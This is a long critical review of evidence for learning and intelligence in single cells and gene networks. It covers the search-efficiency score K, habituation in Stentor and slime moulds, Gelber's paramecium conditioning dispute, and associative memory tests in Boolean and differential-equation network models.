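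For conditioning, they recommend several control groups. One group receives only the neutral stimulus, one only the unconditioned stimulus, and one neither. The most important group receives both but never together, in the order ABBA BAAB, where A is the neutral stimulus and B the unconditioned one. This group needs twice as many trials, because each trial contains one stimulus instead of two. If the paired group has ten minutes between trials, the unpaired group should have five, so that both receive the neutral stimulus about equally often. Otherwise, a difference between the groups might reflect how often they received the stimulus rather than whether they learned an association.

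Some organisms may have no neutral stimulus because they react to everything. Abramson and Levin suggest pairing a weak stimulus with a strong one of the same kind, such as a dim light that makes an eyelid twitch and a bright light that closes it. If the dim light comes to close the eye fully, and does so more than in an unpaired group, the organism has learned to associate them. They also describe a test of whether consequences can change behaviour. The experimenter takes organisms that naturally move towards light and shocks one group whenever they approach it. A second group receives just as much light and shock, but at unrelated times. If only the first group stops approaching the light, the shock has worked as a punishment.

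In two other examples, the apparatus hid an ability, and stopping after the first attempt would have produced a false negative. Crabs held in clamps were poor at learning to press a lever, but crabs enclosed in a small box learned to do it. Stingless bees restrained in tubes showed no conditioning of the proboscis, the tubular mouthpart, but learned quickly in small bottles where they could reach the stimuli through a screen.

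These cases are good evidence that one failure proves little about a cell. But someone who believes that cells are intelligent can also use them to justify trying again after every failure, and chance will eventually produce a success. Suppose that a cell cannot learn, and that each experiment has a 5% chance of suggesting that it can. After 20 different set-ups, the chance of at least one false success is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Abramson and Levin allow preliminary trials without controls but require controls in the formal experiment. Repeating the successful set-up on fresh organisms and reporting how many other set-ups failed would help as much as controls.

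A system may also need only a very simple mechanism to pass the easiest tests. In *Engineering Basal Cognition*, Pla-Mauri and Solé (2026) explored how minimal genetic circuits could produce habituation and sensitization in single cells. If a few genes are enough, habituation is a sensible first test, but passing it does not place a cell very far along Levin's axis. Ned Block has also argued that no behavioural test, however hard, can establish intelligence.

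### A score for search efficiency

Training experiments show whether a system has some ability, but not how an amoeba compares with a flatworm. In *Cognition All the Way Down 2.0*, Chis-Ciure and Levin propose a single score for such comparisons. They treat intelligence as efficient search, and the score measures how much more efficiently a system reaches its goal than it would by searching blindly.

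They begin by defining a problem space with five parts:

- the states (S) that the system can be in, including its starting states and goal states;
- the operators (O), which are the moves that take it from one state to another, each with a cost;
- the constraints (C), which list the moves that are physically impossible from a given state;
- the evaluation (E), which rates how good each state is for the system;
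- the horizon (H), which is how many steps ahead the system can take into account.

Let B be the average total cost for a blind searcher, which picks at random among the permitted moves until it reaches a goal state. Let A be the average total cost for the system itself. The score, K, is the logarithm of their ratio:

K = log₁₀(B / A)

A system that does only as well as chance scores 0, and one that does worse has a negative score. A system that reaches the goal with a tenth of the effort of a blind search scores 1, and one that needs only a hundredth scores 2. When a search has independent stages whose efficiency gains multiply, their scores add.

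A mouse starts at square 0 of a corridor of 11 squares, numbered 0 to 10, with a wall behind square 0 and food on square 10. A blind searcher tosses a coin at every square to decide whether to step forwards or back, except at the wall, where it can only go forwards. On average it needs 10², or 100, steps to reach the food. A mouse that walks straight there takes 10 steps, so K = log₁₀(100/10) = 1. If the mouse takes 20 steps, K falls to log₁₀ 5, or about 0.7.

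A clockwork mouse pointed at the food would also take 10 steps and score 1. The experimenter can correct this within the definition, because the costs are averages and the constraints can include obstacles. If some trials start the toy facing the wrong way, it gets stuck and never arrives, and its average cost becomes infinite. But K measures flexibility only when the experimenter includes situations that require it.

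Chis-Ciure and Levin's first biological case is *Dictyostelium*, a soil amoeba that follows a chemical called cyclic AMP. The cell has to cross ten times its length, or 100 micrometres. Undirected cells spread randomly at a measured rate, D, of 30 to 40 square micrometres a minute. A blind search takes roughly the distance squared divided by D, which is 10,000/40 to 10,000/30 minutes, or 15,000 to 20,000 seconds. Chis-Ciure and Levin say a cell following the chemical takes about 100 seconds. It is therefore 150 to 200 times faster than blind search, and K is between 2.18 and 2.30.

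K depends as much on the amoeba's travel time as on the time a blind search would take. Covering 100 micrometres in 100 seconds requires a speed of 60 micrometres a minute. At 10 micrometres a minute, the journey would take 600 seconds and K would be about 1.4 to 1.5. The amoeba's goal is also uncertain. Chis-Ciure and Levin describe it as heading for food, but *Dictyostelium* cells are best known for releasing cyclic AMP when they starve, as a signal to gather. K is the same for either goal because the cell travels the same path in the same time. To find out which goal the cell has, an experimenter would have to put food in one place and cyclic AMP in another.

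Their second case is the planarian that loses its head in barium and grows a new one that tolerates barium. In the experiments they draw on, about 83% of worms lost the tissue at the front within 72 hours, and a complete, tolerant head had grown by day 37. The new heads differed from ordinary ones in the activity of about 2,700 of the 138,026 gene sequences the researchers examined. Chis-Ciure and Levin suppose that tolerance requires a change in ten of these 2,700 at once, and there are about 5.6 × 10²⁷ ways to choose ten.

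They then imagine each of the worm's roughly 100,000 stem cells trying one new combination per 30-hour division cycle. Trying every combination would take about 6 × 10²⁷ seconds, or 190 billion billion years. The worm took 37 days, about 3.2 million seconds, so K is about 21. They call this a minimum because they limited the blind search to genes that the worm is known to have adjusted and let it use all the stem cells at once.

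### Who chooses the blind searcher?

Small changes to the corridor can change the mouse's score, K, even when the mouse does the same thing. If the corridor extends another ten squares behind the starting point, the blind searcher wastes time there and needs 300 steps on average. The mouse still takes 10 steps, but K rises from 1 to 1.48. If the rules forbid turning back, the blind searcher also arrives in 10 steps and K is 0.

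The amoeba's score is fairly stable by comparison. Chis-Ciure and Levin note that another standard formula for random movement halves the blind time, which lowers K to between 1.88 and 2.00. The worm's score is much less secure because it depends on the number ten, which they assumed and did not measure. Their own method gives very different results for other assumptions:

| Genes that must change together | Sequences to choose from | K |
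|---|---|---|
| 10 | 138,026 | About 38 |
| 10 | 2,700 | About 21 |
| 3 | 2,700 | About 3 |
| 2 | 2,700 | About 0.1 |

If only two genes had to change, blind search through every pair would take about 45 days, hardly longer than the worm took. We therefore can't call 21 a minimum without separate evidence that at least ten genes are necessary. The calculation also assumes that exactly one combination works. If one in every billion combinations worked, K would fall from 21 to 12.

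We also can't tell from a high score whether the worm searched or used a stock response. If it used a stock response, evolution did most of the searching. Levin argues that planarians never meet barium in nature and that their cells don't turn over fast enough for natural selection among them to find the answer within a few weeks. But he also suggests that the cells might recognise barium's effects as similar to those of substances that overexcite nerves, and respond in the same way. That would be impressive generalisation, but a blind search through 10²⁷ combinations would then be the wrong comparison.

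The horizon depends on similar choices. Chis-Ciure and Levin give the amoeba a horizon of about one step and the worm one of about 22,000, which they read as a huge increase in predictive depth. The worm's figure comes from dividing six hours, the length of one phase of its stem cells' division cycle, into one-second steps. With one-minute steps, it would be 360. Neither figure is evidence that a worm looks ahead, and neither is used to calculate K.

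Chis-Ciure and Levin accept that K "is only as good as the null model", meaning the blind searcher, which must face exactly the same states, constraints and costs as the real system. Their own example raises a problem. In a circuit of 10,000 neurons, a random searcher might explore connection strengths, firing rates or whole sequences of spikes, and each choice gives a different K. They reply that using K requires researchers to state such choices openly, so that others can dispute them. They chose chance as the baseline because it does not favour any species or kind of material. Some may object that every organism obviously beats chance, but they answer that K makes this claim measurable, so that experiments can refute it.

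Openness is a real advantage over arguing about whether a cell "really" decides, and it is what makes the table above possible. It doesn't solve the problem of comparison, though. Suppose that two systems face the same problem at costs A₁ and A₂. The difference between their scores is

K₁ − K₂ = log₁₀(B / A₁) − log₁₀(B / A₂) = log₁₀(A₂ / A₁)

Comparing a normal amoeba with a mutant on the same task doesn't require the blind baseline B, because timing them both is enough. The baseline matters only when the problems differ, as they do for the amoeba and the worm, and then the result depends on how someone defined each problem. Chis-Ciure and Levin want to place amoebas, planarians and the vertebrate cortex on one scale, but the gap between the amoeba's 2 and the worm's 21 mostly reflects the difference between wandering along a line and choosing ten items from 2,700.

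A harder baseline would often be more informative. Following Morgan's canon, an amoeba could be compared with a simple device that has two chemical sensors and crossed wires, like one of Braitenberg's vehicles, which could also steer up a gradient of cyclic AMP. If the device took 120 seconds to cover the distance that the amoeba covers in 100, the amoeba's score against it would be log₁₀ 1.2, or about 0.08.

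## Single cells: a century of disputed learning experiments

The American zoologist Herbert Spencer Jennings suspected that people underrate microbes partly because they are small. *Cellular Autonomy in Evolution* (Money, 2026) quotes his remark that if an amoeba were a large animal that people met every day, they would attribute pleasure, pain, hunger and desire to it for the same reasons they do to a dog. Jennings argued in *Behavior of the Lower Organisms* (1906) that single cells can learn, and biologists have disagreed ever since.

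Jennings's main opponent was the physiologist Jacques Loeb, who explained the movements of such organisms by tropisms. A tropism is a fixed reaction to a stimulus, such as light or gravity, that acts unequally on the two sides of the body. Braitenberg's lamp-seeking vehicles react in this way. A tropism involves no learning, so the same stimulus should keep producing the same response, but Jennings had found a cell whose response to the same stimulus changed.

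### A cell that varies its response

*Stentor roeseli* is a trumpet-shaped pond cell, just large enough to see without a microscope. It anchors itself to debris with mucus and sweeps food into its mouth with beating hairs called cilia. Jennings repeatedly puffed carmine, a red powder, at a cell. The cell bent away, then altered the beat of its cilia, then contracted, and finally let go and swam off. The stimulus had stayed the same, so something inside the cell had apparently changed. In *Reconsidering the evidence for learning in single cells*, Gershman, Balbi and colleagues (2021) note that Jennings was careful to rule out fatigue. He also thought the change was useful to the cell, which "reacts in a more effective way than before".

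In 1967 two behaviourists, Reynierse and Walsh, reported that they could not reproduce the sequence, and specialists stopped believing in it. According to Scientific American, the Harvard biologist Jeremy Gunawardena later discovered that they had used the wrong species. Unable to get *Stentor roeseli*, they had substituted *Stentor coeruleus*, which prefers swimming to staying put and swam off whenever they gave it carmine. Gershman and colleagues, including Gunawardena, think experts were less critical of the 1967 experiment because it gave the result they expected. Levin's argument about overlooked abilities depends on cases like this one.

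For *A Complex Hierarchy of Avoidance Behaviors in a Single-Cell Eukaryote* (2019), Dexter, Prabakaran and Gunawardena found the right species in an English golf course pond and repeated Jennings's work. They nearly failed as well. Their cells rarely reacted to carmine, so they switched to plastic beads in a solution of sodium azide, a poison. They admit they could easily have concluded that Jennings's procedure did not work.

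They filmed the cells and counted how often one behaviour came before another. They reasoned that if the order were random, a given pattern should appear in about half of N cells, with a standard deviation of √N/2. For 44 cells, the expected count is 22 and the standard deviation is 3.3. The z-score is the number of standard deviations between the expected and observed counts.

| Pattern | Cells showing it | z |
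|---|---|---|
| Contraction at some point before detachment | 44 of 44 | 6.6 |
| Bending or altered cilia at some point before detachment | 30 of 44 | 2.4 |
| Bending or altered cilia before the first contraction | 40 of 44 | 5.4 |

One half is a doubtful baseline for the first two rows, because any common behaviour will probably occur before the last one. The bottom row is a better test of order because contractions outnumbered the milder responses in the recordings, so a random order would usually have put a contraction first.

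Few cells went through the whole sequence, and individuals varied a great deal, which Jennings had not mentioned. Dexter and colleagues also found something new about the final step. The share of cells still attached fell exponentially with the number of contractions, at a rate of 0.689, so the chance of leaving after any one contraction was

p = 1 − e^(−0.689) = 0.50

Each time, the cell seems equally likely to contract or detach. About one in eight cells would still be attached after three contractions, and a cell that had contracted five times would be no more likely to detach next time than one that had contracted once. The cell seems to make this choice without any memory of what it has done.

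Jennings was right about the behaviour, but that does not show that the cell learned. Dexter and colleagues call the behaviour decision-making and distinguish it from both habituation and conditioning. The progression from mild to strong responses requires some change that outlasts a single puff, but that change might have been in the water. Dexter and colleagues acknowledge that azide may have accumulated over several puffs. A cell with fixed reactions, bending at a low dose and contracting at a higher one, would then respond in the same order. Replacing the water between puffs would be one way to test this.

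### Habituation in Stentor

*Stentor coeruleus*, the species whose behavior misled the 1967 researchers, has proved an excellent subject for another kind of experiment. When somebody taps its dish, an anchored cell contracts into a ball, which protects it but stops it from feeding. After enough harmless taps, it stays extended. David Wood showed in 1969 that this decline in response depends on how many taps the cell has received, not on how many times it has contracted. That is good evidence against fatigue, which should depend on the number of contractions.

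In a much larger experiment at Harvard, described in *A quantitative portrait of habituation in Stentor coeruleus*, a machine tapped the cells 60 times, at intervals of one, two or three minutes. The cells rested for between one and five hours and then received 60 more taps. The researchers tested 100 cells in each of 12 combinations of tap interval and rest time, which gave them 144,000 records of whether a cell contracted. When the taps came a minute apart, the typical cell's chance of contracting halved after 11 taps. After an hour's rest, the cells had regained about 70% of their original responsiveness, and they then needed 36% fewer taps for their chance of contracting to halve from this new level.

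Psychologists call this faster second round potentiation, and they find it in animals too. One of the paper's reviewers, who had seen the effect in earlier experiments, had always half suspected that the cells hadn't fully recovered from the first round. To test this, the researchers compared the two rounds from points at which the cells were equally likely to contract. If the cells had resumed where they left off, they should have habituated at the same speed in both rounds from those points. Instead they habituated faster in the second, and the reviewer accepted that potentiation was real.

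The group's average response declines smoothly, but in *Single-cell analysis of habituation in Stentor coeruleus*, Rajan, Makushok and colleagues (2023) found that single cells tapped once a minute seem to switch quite abruptly from responding to ignoring the taps. The average is smooth because the cells switch at different times. The Harvard data show the same pattern for taps a minute apart, though cells tapped less often changed more gradually.

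Researchers have also begun to look for the molecules responsible. In *Molecular pathways for learning in the single-cell Stentor coeruleus* (2026), Rajan, Albright and colleagues gave the cells two drugs that block the production of new proteins. Such drugs generally interfere with lasting memories in animals, but they made *Stentor* habituate faster and remember for longer, according to the team's summary, reproduced in Neuroscience News' *How a Brainless Organism Learns Using Neuron-Like Machinery*. Perhaps habituation in this cell involves losing the receptors that detect taps, which a cell that cannot make proteins cannot replace. UCSF's *No Brain Required* (2026) announced that *Stentor* learns with machinery like that of human neurons. Some of the components may well be shared, but *Stentor* doesn't seem to use them in the same way.

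### Habituation in slime moulds

*Physarum polycephalum* is a yellow slime mould that lives in forest litter. It is a single cell with many nuclei and can grow to several square metres. In *Habituation in non-neural organisms*, Boisseau, Vogel and Dussutour (2016) made 410 slime moulds cross a short bridge of jelly every day to reach food. The bridge contained quinine for 140 of them, caffeine for 70, and neither for the other 200. Slime moulds avoid both chemicals, though the doses were too low to harm them.

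On the first day, slime moulds facing a plain bridge took about an hour to touch it and another hour to cross. Those facing a bridge with quinine took two and a half hours to touch it and four more to cross, on a very thin strand. Those facing a bridge with caffeine took nearly five hours to touch it but crossed at the normal speed. Over the next five days, the quinine group began to cross twice as fast, and both groups put out strands as broad as those on plain bridges. The quinine group still crossed a little more slowly than normal, and the caffeine group still took longer than normal to touch the bridge.

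On the sixth day, Boisseau and colleagues switched some of the trained slime moulds from quinine to caffeine or the reverse, and these behaved as if they had never been trained. After then spending two days with plain bridges, the slime moulds regained their full reaction to quinine and part of their reaction to caffeine.

The swap rules out general fatigue, but it doesn't fully rule out a dulled sense. If quinine and caffeine act on different receptors, the quinine receptors alone might have stopped working properly. Boisseau and colleagues conclude that the change probably happens in the sensors, but they still call it habituation. Its persistence from one day to the next supports this, since sensory adaptation often wears off much sooner. Still, it is hard to distinguish sensing from learning in a cell without nerves.

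Later work suggests that the memory might consist of absorbed salt. In *Memory inception and preservation in slime moulds*, Boussard, Delescluse and colleagues (2019) trained slime moulds with salt. According to CNRS's *Slime mould absorbs substances to memorise them*, those that had crossed salty ground for six days contained ten times more salt than untrained ones. They excreted the salt within two days and lost the habituation as they did. Two hours after the researchers injected salt into untrained slime moulds, the moulds behaved as if they had been trained.

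That result is unusually clear, but it also makes the ability look less impressive. A slime mould full of salt may tolerate a salty bridge because the difference in salt concentration between them is smaller. Stored salt could also explain how habituation spreads when a trained slime mould fuses with an untrained one, as Quanta Magazine (2018) reported. Under the definition used by Biswas and colleagues, the stored salt still counts as memory, because past experience has specifically changed future behaviour. It fits less well with the view that memory must be a record of the past, separate from the stimulus itself.

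Salt may not fully explain the habituation. *Relation between learning process and morphology of transport tube network* describes an independent replication with quinine, in which slime moulds habituated after four days. Over those days, the tubes that carry fluid through the body changed from a branching tree into a mesh. The researchers reasoned that breaking up the tubes should make no difference if only absorbed quinine mattered, but disrupting or redirecting the network changed the trained behaviour.

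Boisseau and colleagues chose to study changes within one lifetime because earlier claims about learning in bacteria mostly involved changes over many generations, which critics called adaptation rather than learning. The same question arises for Georgia Tech's *Bacteria Can Learn and Form Memories Without a Brain*, which describes bacteria that store memories of past conditions across generations. A bacterium that inherits a useful chemical state from its parent is benefiting from an ancestor's experience rather than its own.

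### How a small circuit can habituate

Habituation doesn't require complicated machinery. It needs a substance that suppresses the response and lasts longer than the stimulus. A minimal version works as follows:

1. A tap activates a receptor, which triggers a contraction and also releases an inhibitor.
2. The contraction ends, but some of the inhibitor remains.
3. The next tap meets this leftover inhibitor, so it produces a weaker response, and it releases more inhibitor.
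4. When the taps stop, the inhibitor breaks down and the response returns.

Let M be the amount of inhibitor present just before a tap, and let the strength of the response be R = 1/(1 + M). Suppose that each tap adds one unit of inhibitor and that a fraction s of the total survives until the next tap. Then

M (next tap) = s × (M + 1)

If half the inhibitor survives between taps, M goes from 0 to 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875, and the response falls from 1 to 0.67, 0.57 and 0.53 before levelling off at 0.5. If the taps come closer together, so that 80% survives, the response levels off at 0.2. The circuit therefore shares another property of habituation in animals, that more frequent stimuli weaken the response more. Each tap releases the inhibitor whether or not the cell contracts, which fits what Wood found.

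However, this circuit does not recover the way animals do. Animals recover sooner after frequent stimuli than after infrequent ones, but in the circuit, frequent taps leave more inhibitor behind, so recovery takes longer. Recovery to 90% of the original response takes about 4.2 half-lives of the inhibitor in the first example and 5.5 in the second. *Stentor*, like animals, recovers sooner after frequent stimuli. After an hour's rest, cells tapped one minute apart were back to 70% of their original responsiveness, compared with 47% for taps two minutes apart and 33% for taps three minutes apart.

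A second inhibitor can solve the problem if it builds up and breaks down much more slowly than the first. Sixty taps a minute apart take an hour, so mainly the fast inhibitor builds up, and it soon breaks down. Sixty taps three minutes apart take three hours, during which the fast inhibitor breaks down between taps while the slow one gradually builds up. The cell then needs a long time to recover.

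Eckert, Vidal-Saez and colleagues (2024), in *Biochemically plausible models of habituation for single-cell learning*, modeled habituation using the kinds of reactions that occur in real cells. They built the models from common arrangements such as negative feedback, in which a response produces its own inhibitor. Harvard Medical School's *How Cells Habituate* describes four such networks, each with two forms of memory storage. Eckert and colleagues found that the separation between fast and slow processes helps explain the standard features of habituation, and that their models reproduce all the features that involve only one kind of stimulus.

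That leaves out dishabituation and the switch to a different stimulus, the tests that best distinguish habituation from fatigue. A cell could pass the second test fairly easily by having a separate circuit for each stimulus. The Harvard group also doubts that the models show true potentiation. In equations like these, a memory fades towards zero without reaching it, so faster learning in the second round might just reflect memory left over from the first. The group thinks *Stentor* needs a slower memory that changes how quickly the faster one forms.

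These models make it much easier to believe that a cell can habituate, but the effect also occurs in some non-living materials, which respond less and less to repeated doses of hydrogen and recover when left alone.

### Spaced signals in human cells

People remember more from several short study sessions than from one long session of the same total length. Nikolay Kukushkin and Thomas Carew of New York University, with two colleagues, looked for the same spacing effect in human cells from outside the brain. Quanta Magazine's *What Can a Cell Remember* (2025) describes how kidney cells grown in a dish could register the timing of chemical signals. The researchers gave some cells several short, spaced pulses and others a single pulse as long as all the short ones combined, then measured how strongly a "memory gene" switched on.

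The team's own account, *Humans, sea slugs, kidney cells*, reports that the single long pulse switched the gene on less strongly and had a weaker effect on several molecules that neurons use to form memories. Kukushkin objects to reporters putting quotation marks around "memory" when they write about these cells. He told PsyPost's *Neuroscientists just discovered memory processes in non-brain cells* that "this is not metaphorical memory", because the process has the same evolutionary origin and the same use as in neurons.

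The shared molecules are evidence for continuity between neurons and other cells, but the spacing effect can arise from a simpler mechanism than the word "learning" suggests. For example, a signalling pathway might respond only during the first three minutes of any pulse and then need ten minutes to reset. Four three-minute pulses with ten-minute gaps would activate it for twelve minutes in total, while one twelve-minute pulse would activate it for only three. Pla-Mauri and Solé tried to produce this effect, among others, with minimal genetic circuits.

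The experiment also skips the early stages of learning in an animal. A student's neurons receive chemical signals because the student has read something, whereas the researchers gave the kidney cells their signals directly. The cells kept a trace of when the signals came, which was all there was for them to learn. So the study is evidence about how a cell might strengthen a memory, but much weaker evidence about whether kidney cells form memories in the body.

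### Gelber's baited wire

The most disputed experiments have been on conditioning, in which a cell has to connect two kinds of stimulus, whereas habituation and the spacing effect each involve a response to only one.

As a graduate student in psychology at Indiana University, Beatrice Gelber trained *Paramecium aurelia*, a swimming cell that feeds on bacteria. In an experiment published in 1952, she repeatedly dipped a wire into a drop of fluid containing the cells, for 15 seconds at a time, and coated the wire with bacteria on every third dip. She then dipped a clean wire and counted how many cells clung to it. More cells did so than before training, and more than in an untrained group.

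The cells might only have got used to the wire, so in a second experiment Gelber dipped a clean wire just as often for another group. These cells did not come to cling to it. In later work she found that trained cells did not approach the wire in the dark. She also found that they still responded three hours after training if the trials had been well spaced, but not if they had been close together. She eventually reported memories lasting up to 12 hours.

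The psychologist Donald Jensen thought Gelber's results came from the bacteria she fed the cells rather than from learning. Bacteria left in the fluid could have attracted the cells to where the wire had been, or made them more likely to cling to surfaces. He took samples after training and found many more bacteria near the wire than far from it. Gelber answered that she stirred the fluid between trials, and Jensen replied that her stirring wasn't enough. She also objected that he had used far more bacteria than she had, and reported that food together with the wire drew a stronger response from trained cells than food alone.

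Jensen also made a more general complaint, that Gelber overestimated what a paramecium could sense and do. He said it was more like an earthworm blundering through soil than a hungry dog. A commentator named Kellogg pointed out in 1958 that this was a poor comparison, because earthworms can learn. Jensen was also relying on a judgement about paramecia that experiments are supposed to test.

In the same year, Katz and Deterline repeated Gelber's experiment and got the same result. But when they stirred the fluid vigorously after the last training trial and retested the cells, the effect vanished. They concluded that the stirring had dispersed the leftover bacteria. The psychologist James McConnell was unconvinced, remarking that even a well-trained rat might not run its maze just after being shaken. Some later reviewers did not mention Gelber, and most of those who did sided with the critics.

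Gershman and colleagues reconsidered the evidence in 2021 and concluded that she had "convincingly demonstrated Pavlovian conditioning". They explain the stirring result by the later discovery that animals do not learn to respond to a signal if food, or any other outcome paired with it, is just as common without it. Stirring spread bacteria throughout the fluid, so the cells were no longer more likely to find food near the wire.

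This explanation is possible but rather generous. When psychologists weaken conditioning in this way, they usually present the extra food or shocks over many trials. Katz and Deterline stirred only once, so the cells would have had to revise very quickly what they had learned. The explanation also requires that there were bacteria left to spread, which was Jensen's point.

Jensen's theory also has problems. Leftover bacteria should attract a paramecium in the dark as well as in the light, unless darkness changes how it swims or clings. The theory also doesn't obviously explain why only spaced training lasted for three hours. The 1952 experiments, as Gershman and colleagues describe them, lacked the unpaired group that Abramson and Levin consider most important. It would have been even simpler to move the trained cells into fresh fluid before testing them. If they still gathered on a clean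 wire, and cells from the unpaired group did not, leftover food could not be the reason.

So I would not call Gelber's case proved, but the critics did not refute it either.

### Conditioning since Gelber

Other attempts to condition single cells have had mixed results. In 1940, French found that paramecia in a narrow tube got faster at escaping from its lower end, apparently because they had learned that swimming down brought relief. Hinkle and Wood tested this explanation on *Stentor* in 1994. Their cells also swam downwards more and more often, but even when the only exit was at the top.

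Hennessey and colleagues produced stronger evidence in 1979. They trained paramecia to avoid a vibration by pairing it with an unpleasant stimulus, and the effect lasted for up to 24 hours. When the two stimuli came at unrelated times, the cells did not learn. Gelber's early experiments lacked this kind of control. But Gershman and colleagues describe the results of training with shocks or heat as inconsistent overall, and call the wider record "equivocal".

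Gershman's laboratory has since tried conditioning *Stentor coeruleus*. Refractor's *Single-celled blob proves you don't need a brain to learn stuff* reports that the researchers gave a few dozen cells a weak tap, which made only some of them contract, followed one second later by a strong tap. They repeated the pair every 45 seconds. The cells became more likely to contract at the weak tap over roughly the first ten pairs, then the response gradually faded. Pairing weak and strong taps in this way resembles the procedure that Abramson and Levin recommend for organisms with no neutral stimulus.

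The later decline is easy to explain as habituation. The early rise could be conditioning or sensitization, and Refractor's article mentions no unpaired group that would tell them apart. Gershman told the magazine that the result surprised him because the evidence from other single-celled organisms was "controversial", a more cautious description than his verdict on Gelber five years earlier.

Amoebas may also be able to learn. Money writes that conditioned amoebas learn to find food from its position in an electric field, and he compares them with Pavlov's dogs. *Anticipation of periodic events influences cell motility in amoeba proteus* (Mueller, Martin and colleagues, 2026) reports that an amoeba's movements can reflect the expected timing of a regular event. A chemical rhythm would have the same effect if it fell into step with the stimulus and continued for a while after the stimulus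 stopped, and the amoeba would not need to connect one event with another.

Habituation in single cells is well supported. Different laboratories have found it in *Stentor* and *Physarum*, with evidence in both that fatigue does not explain it, and there are plausible accounts of how it works. Laboratory experiments clearly show a spacing effect in human cells, but its importance for the body is still unknown. Several experiments have reported positive results for conditioning, but there seems to be no single procedure with an unpaired control group that independent laboratories have repeated successfully. The organisers of McGivernLab's *Investigating Cognition at Microscales*, a workshop held in Edinburgh in November 2026, pointed out that psychologists designed most of these tests for much larger animals, and that nobody has settled whether they suit microbes.

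## Gene regulatory networks: memory and conditioning without rewiring

A cell that habituates must keep some trace of its past, possibly in its genes. Each gene carries the instructions for a product, usually a protein. Some of these proteins attach to the DNA near other genes and raise or lower those genes' activity. A gene regulatory network is a set of genes that influence one another in this way. Biologists draw the network with a point, or node, for each gene and an arrow for each influence, then turn the drawing into a mathematical model that a computer can run.

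Levin's group asked whether Pavlovian conditioning would work on models of gene networks without changing their connections. The obvious way to change what a network does is to change those connections, for instance by editing a gene.

### How a brief input can leave a lasting change

In the simplest kind of model, a Boolean network, each gene is either on or off. Each has a rule that sets its next state from the current states of the genes that influence it, and all the genes update together. Suppose that genes A and B block each other, so that each is on at the next step only if the other is off now. If A is on and B is off, they stay that way. If an experimenter then forces B on for a few steps, A turns off. When the experimenter stops, B stays on because A is off. The genes remain in these new states, though their rules have not changed.

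A Boolean network has fixed rules and a finite number of states, so without outside interference it must eventually settle into a single unchanging state or a repeating cycle. Mathematicians call either one an attractor.

Differential equations allow any level of activity and describe how fast it changes. Let a and b be the amounts of the two products. Each gene makes less of its product when there is more of the other, and each product breaks down in proportion to how much there is:

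da/dt = 2.5/(1 + b²) − a

db/dt = 2.5/(1 + a²) − b

a and b stay constant at a = 2 and b = 0.5, because 2.5/1.25 is 2 and 2.5/5 is 0.5. They also stay constant with the values reversed, and after a small disturbance the pair returns to whichever of these states it was in. If the pair starts with a higher and gene B gets an extra supply of 2 units per unit of time, b overtakes a after about 0.7 time units. The pair settles in the opposite state if the extra supply lasts a full time unit, but returns to its original state if it lasts only half a unit.

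A system with two stable states is bistable. *Improvement of the memory function of a mutual repression network* describes cellular memory as a switch to another steady state that lasts after the input has gone. Sorek, Balaban and Loewenstein (2013) write in *Stochasticity, Bistability and the Wisdom of Crowds* that bistability arises naturally from positive feedback combined with saturation. In the example, the positive feedback comes from gene A blocking the gene that blocks it, and the saturation comes from the limit of 2.5 on production.

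### The training test

Biswas, Manicka, Hoel and Levin published the first broad survey of memory in such networks in 2021, using Boolean models. Levin and Biswas (2022), in *Methods For Modulating The Function Of Biological Regulatory Networks*, a patent application, reproduce the study. The test goes as follows:

1. Start with every gene off and run the network for 500 steps so that it settles.
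2. Choose one gene as the unconditioned stimulus, one as the neutral stimulus and one as the response.
3. As a pretest, flip each stimulus gene separately and hold it. The response gene must flip for the unconditioned stimulus but not for the neutral one.
4. For training, flip both stimulus genes together, hold them for a while, then release them and let the network run.
5. Flip the neutral gene alone. If the response gene now flips, the three genes have passed the test for associative memory.

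The researchers repeated this for every way of assigning the three roles. A network of N genes has N(N − 1)(N − 2) of them, which is 6 for three genes and 13,800 for 25. They also varied the training and the final check, which gave five main types of memory:

| Type | Training | What counts as memory |
|---|---|---|
| Stimulus-only | Unconditioned stimulus | The response stays changed after the stimulus ends |
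| Pairing | Both stimuli together | The response stays changed after both end |
| Transfer | Unconditioned stimulus | The neutral stimulus now changes the response |
| Associative | Both stimuli together | The neutral stimulus now changes the response |
| Consolidation | Both stimuli together | The same, but only after a further delay |

Transfer memory is the network's version of general arousal, since the neutral stimulus starts to trigger the response without ever having accompanied the unconditioned stimulus. Under the 2021 definitions, a set of three genes with transfer memory does not count as having associative memory. This rules out cases in which the unconditioned stimulus alone would have been enough to make the neutral one effective.

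The test still lacks a comparison in which the network gets both stimuli at separate times. *ELM-CLAIM*, a 2026 framework for judging claims about engineered living materials, calls for this control before anyone describes a change as associative, along with a "backward" control in which the stimuli come in reverse order. Both would be easy to add because a programmer can restart the same network from the same state as often as necessary, whereas an animal can go through its first training only once.

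There is also a question about what the final check measures. Consider a network of three genes, U, N and R. U is on at the next step only if U and N are both on now, N follows the same rule, and R copies U. Here U is the unconditioned stimulus, N the neutral one and R the response:

| Experimenter's action | U | N | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lets the network settle | Off | Off | Off |
| Holds U on | On | Off | On |
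| Releases it | Off | Off | Off |
| Holds N on | Off | On | Off |
| Releases it | Off | Off | Off |
| Holds both on | On | On | On |
| Releases both | On | On | On |
| Flips N and holds it | Off | Off | Off |

This counts as associative memory under the published steps, because flipping N did not change R before training but did afterwards. However, N and R both stayed on after training, and flipping N off turned R off, whereas a conditioned dog starts salivating when it hears the metronome.

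Levin and Biswas have a better example. In a model of the mammalian cell cycle, turning the neutral gene on after training turns the response on, as it should. Turning the gene off then turns the response off, and turning it on again brings the response back. It would help to know how many of the successes are like this.

### What the two surveys found

The 2021 survey covered 35 Boolean models from Cell Collective, a public database. None had more than 25 genes, because larger networks take too long to settle. Thirty-two of the 35 had at least one type of memory. The other three were not tested, because no choice of three genes in them passed the pretest. Stimulus-only memory was the most common type, followed by transfer memory.

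Only five networks showed associative memory, including models of neuroblastoma (a childhood cancer), immune cells and human sex determination. In the neuroblastoma model, the gene WEE1 could turn on PP2A but the gene TPX2 could not. After the researchers activated WEE1 and TPX2 together, TPX2 could turn on PP2A alone.

Real genes can be partly active, so Biswas and colleagues repeated the survey in 2022 with differential equations. They took 35 published models from another database, BioModels, some of which describe proteins or metabolites instead of genes. The average network had ten nodes. To stimulate a node, they held it at 100 times its normal maximum or at a hundredth of its normal minimum. They counted a response if the response node's average level at least doubled or fell by at least half.

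Thirty-one of the 35 models had some type of memory, and 30 had stimulus-only memory. Three of the four models without memory had fewer than four nodes. Otherwise, neither the number of nodes nor of connections predicted how much memory a network had. The 2021 survey found more memory in vertebrate networks than in invertebrate ones, which its researchers thought might reflect vertebrates' more complex development. The 2022 survey found no such pattern.

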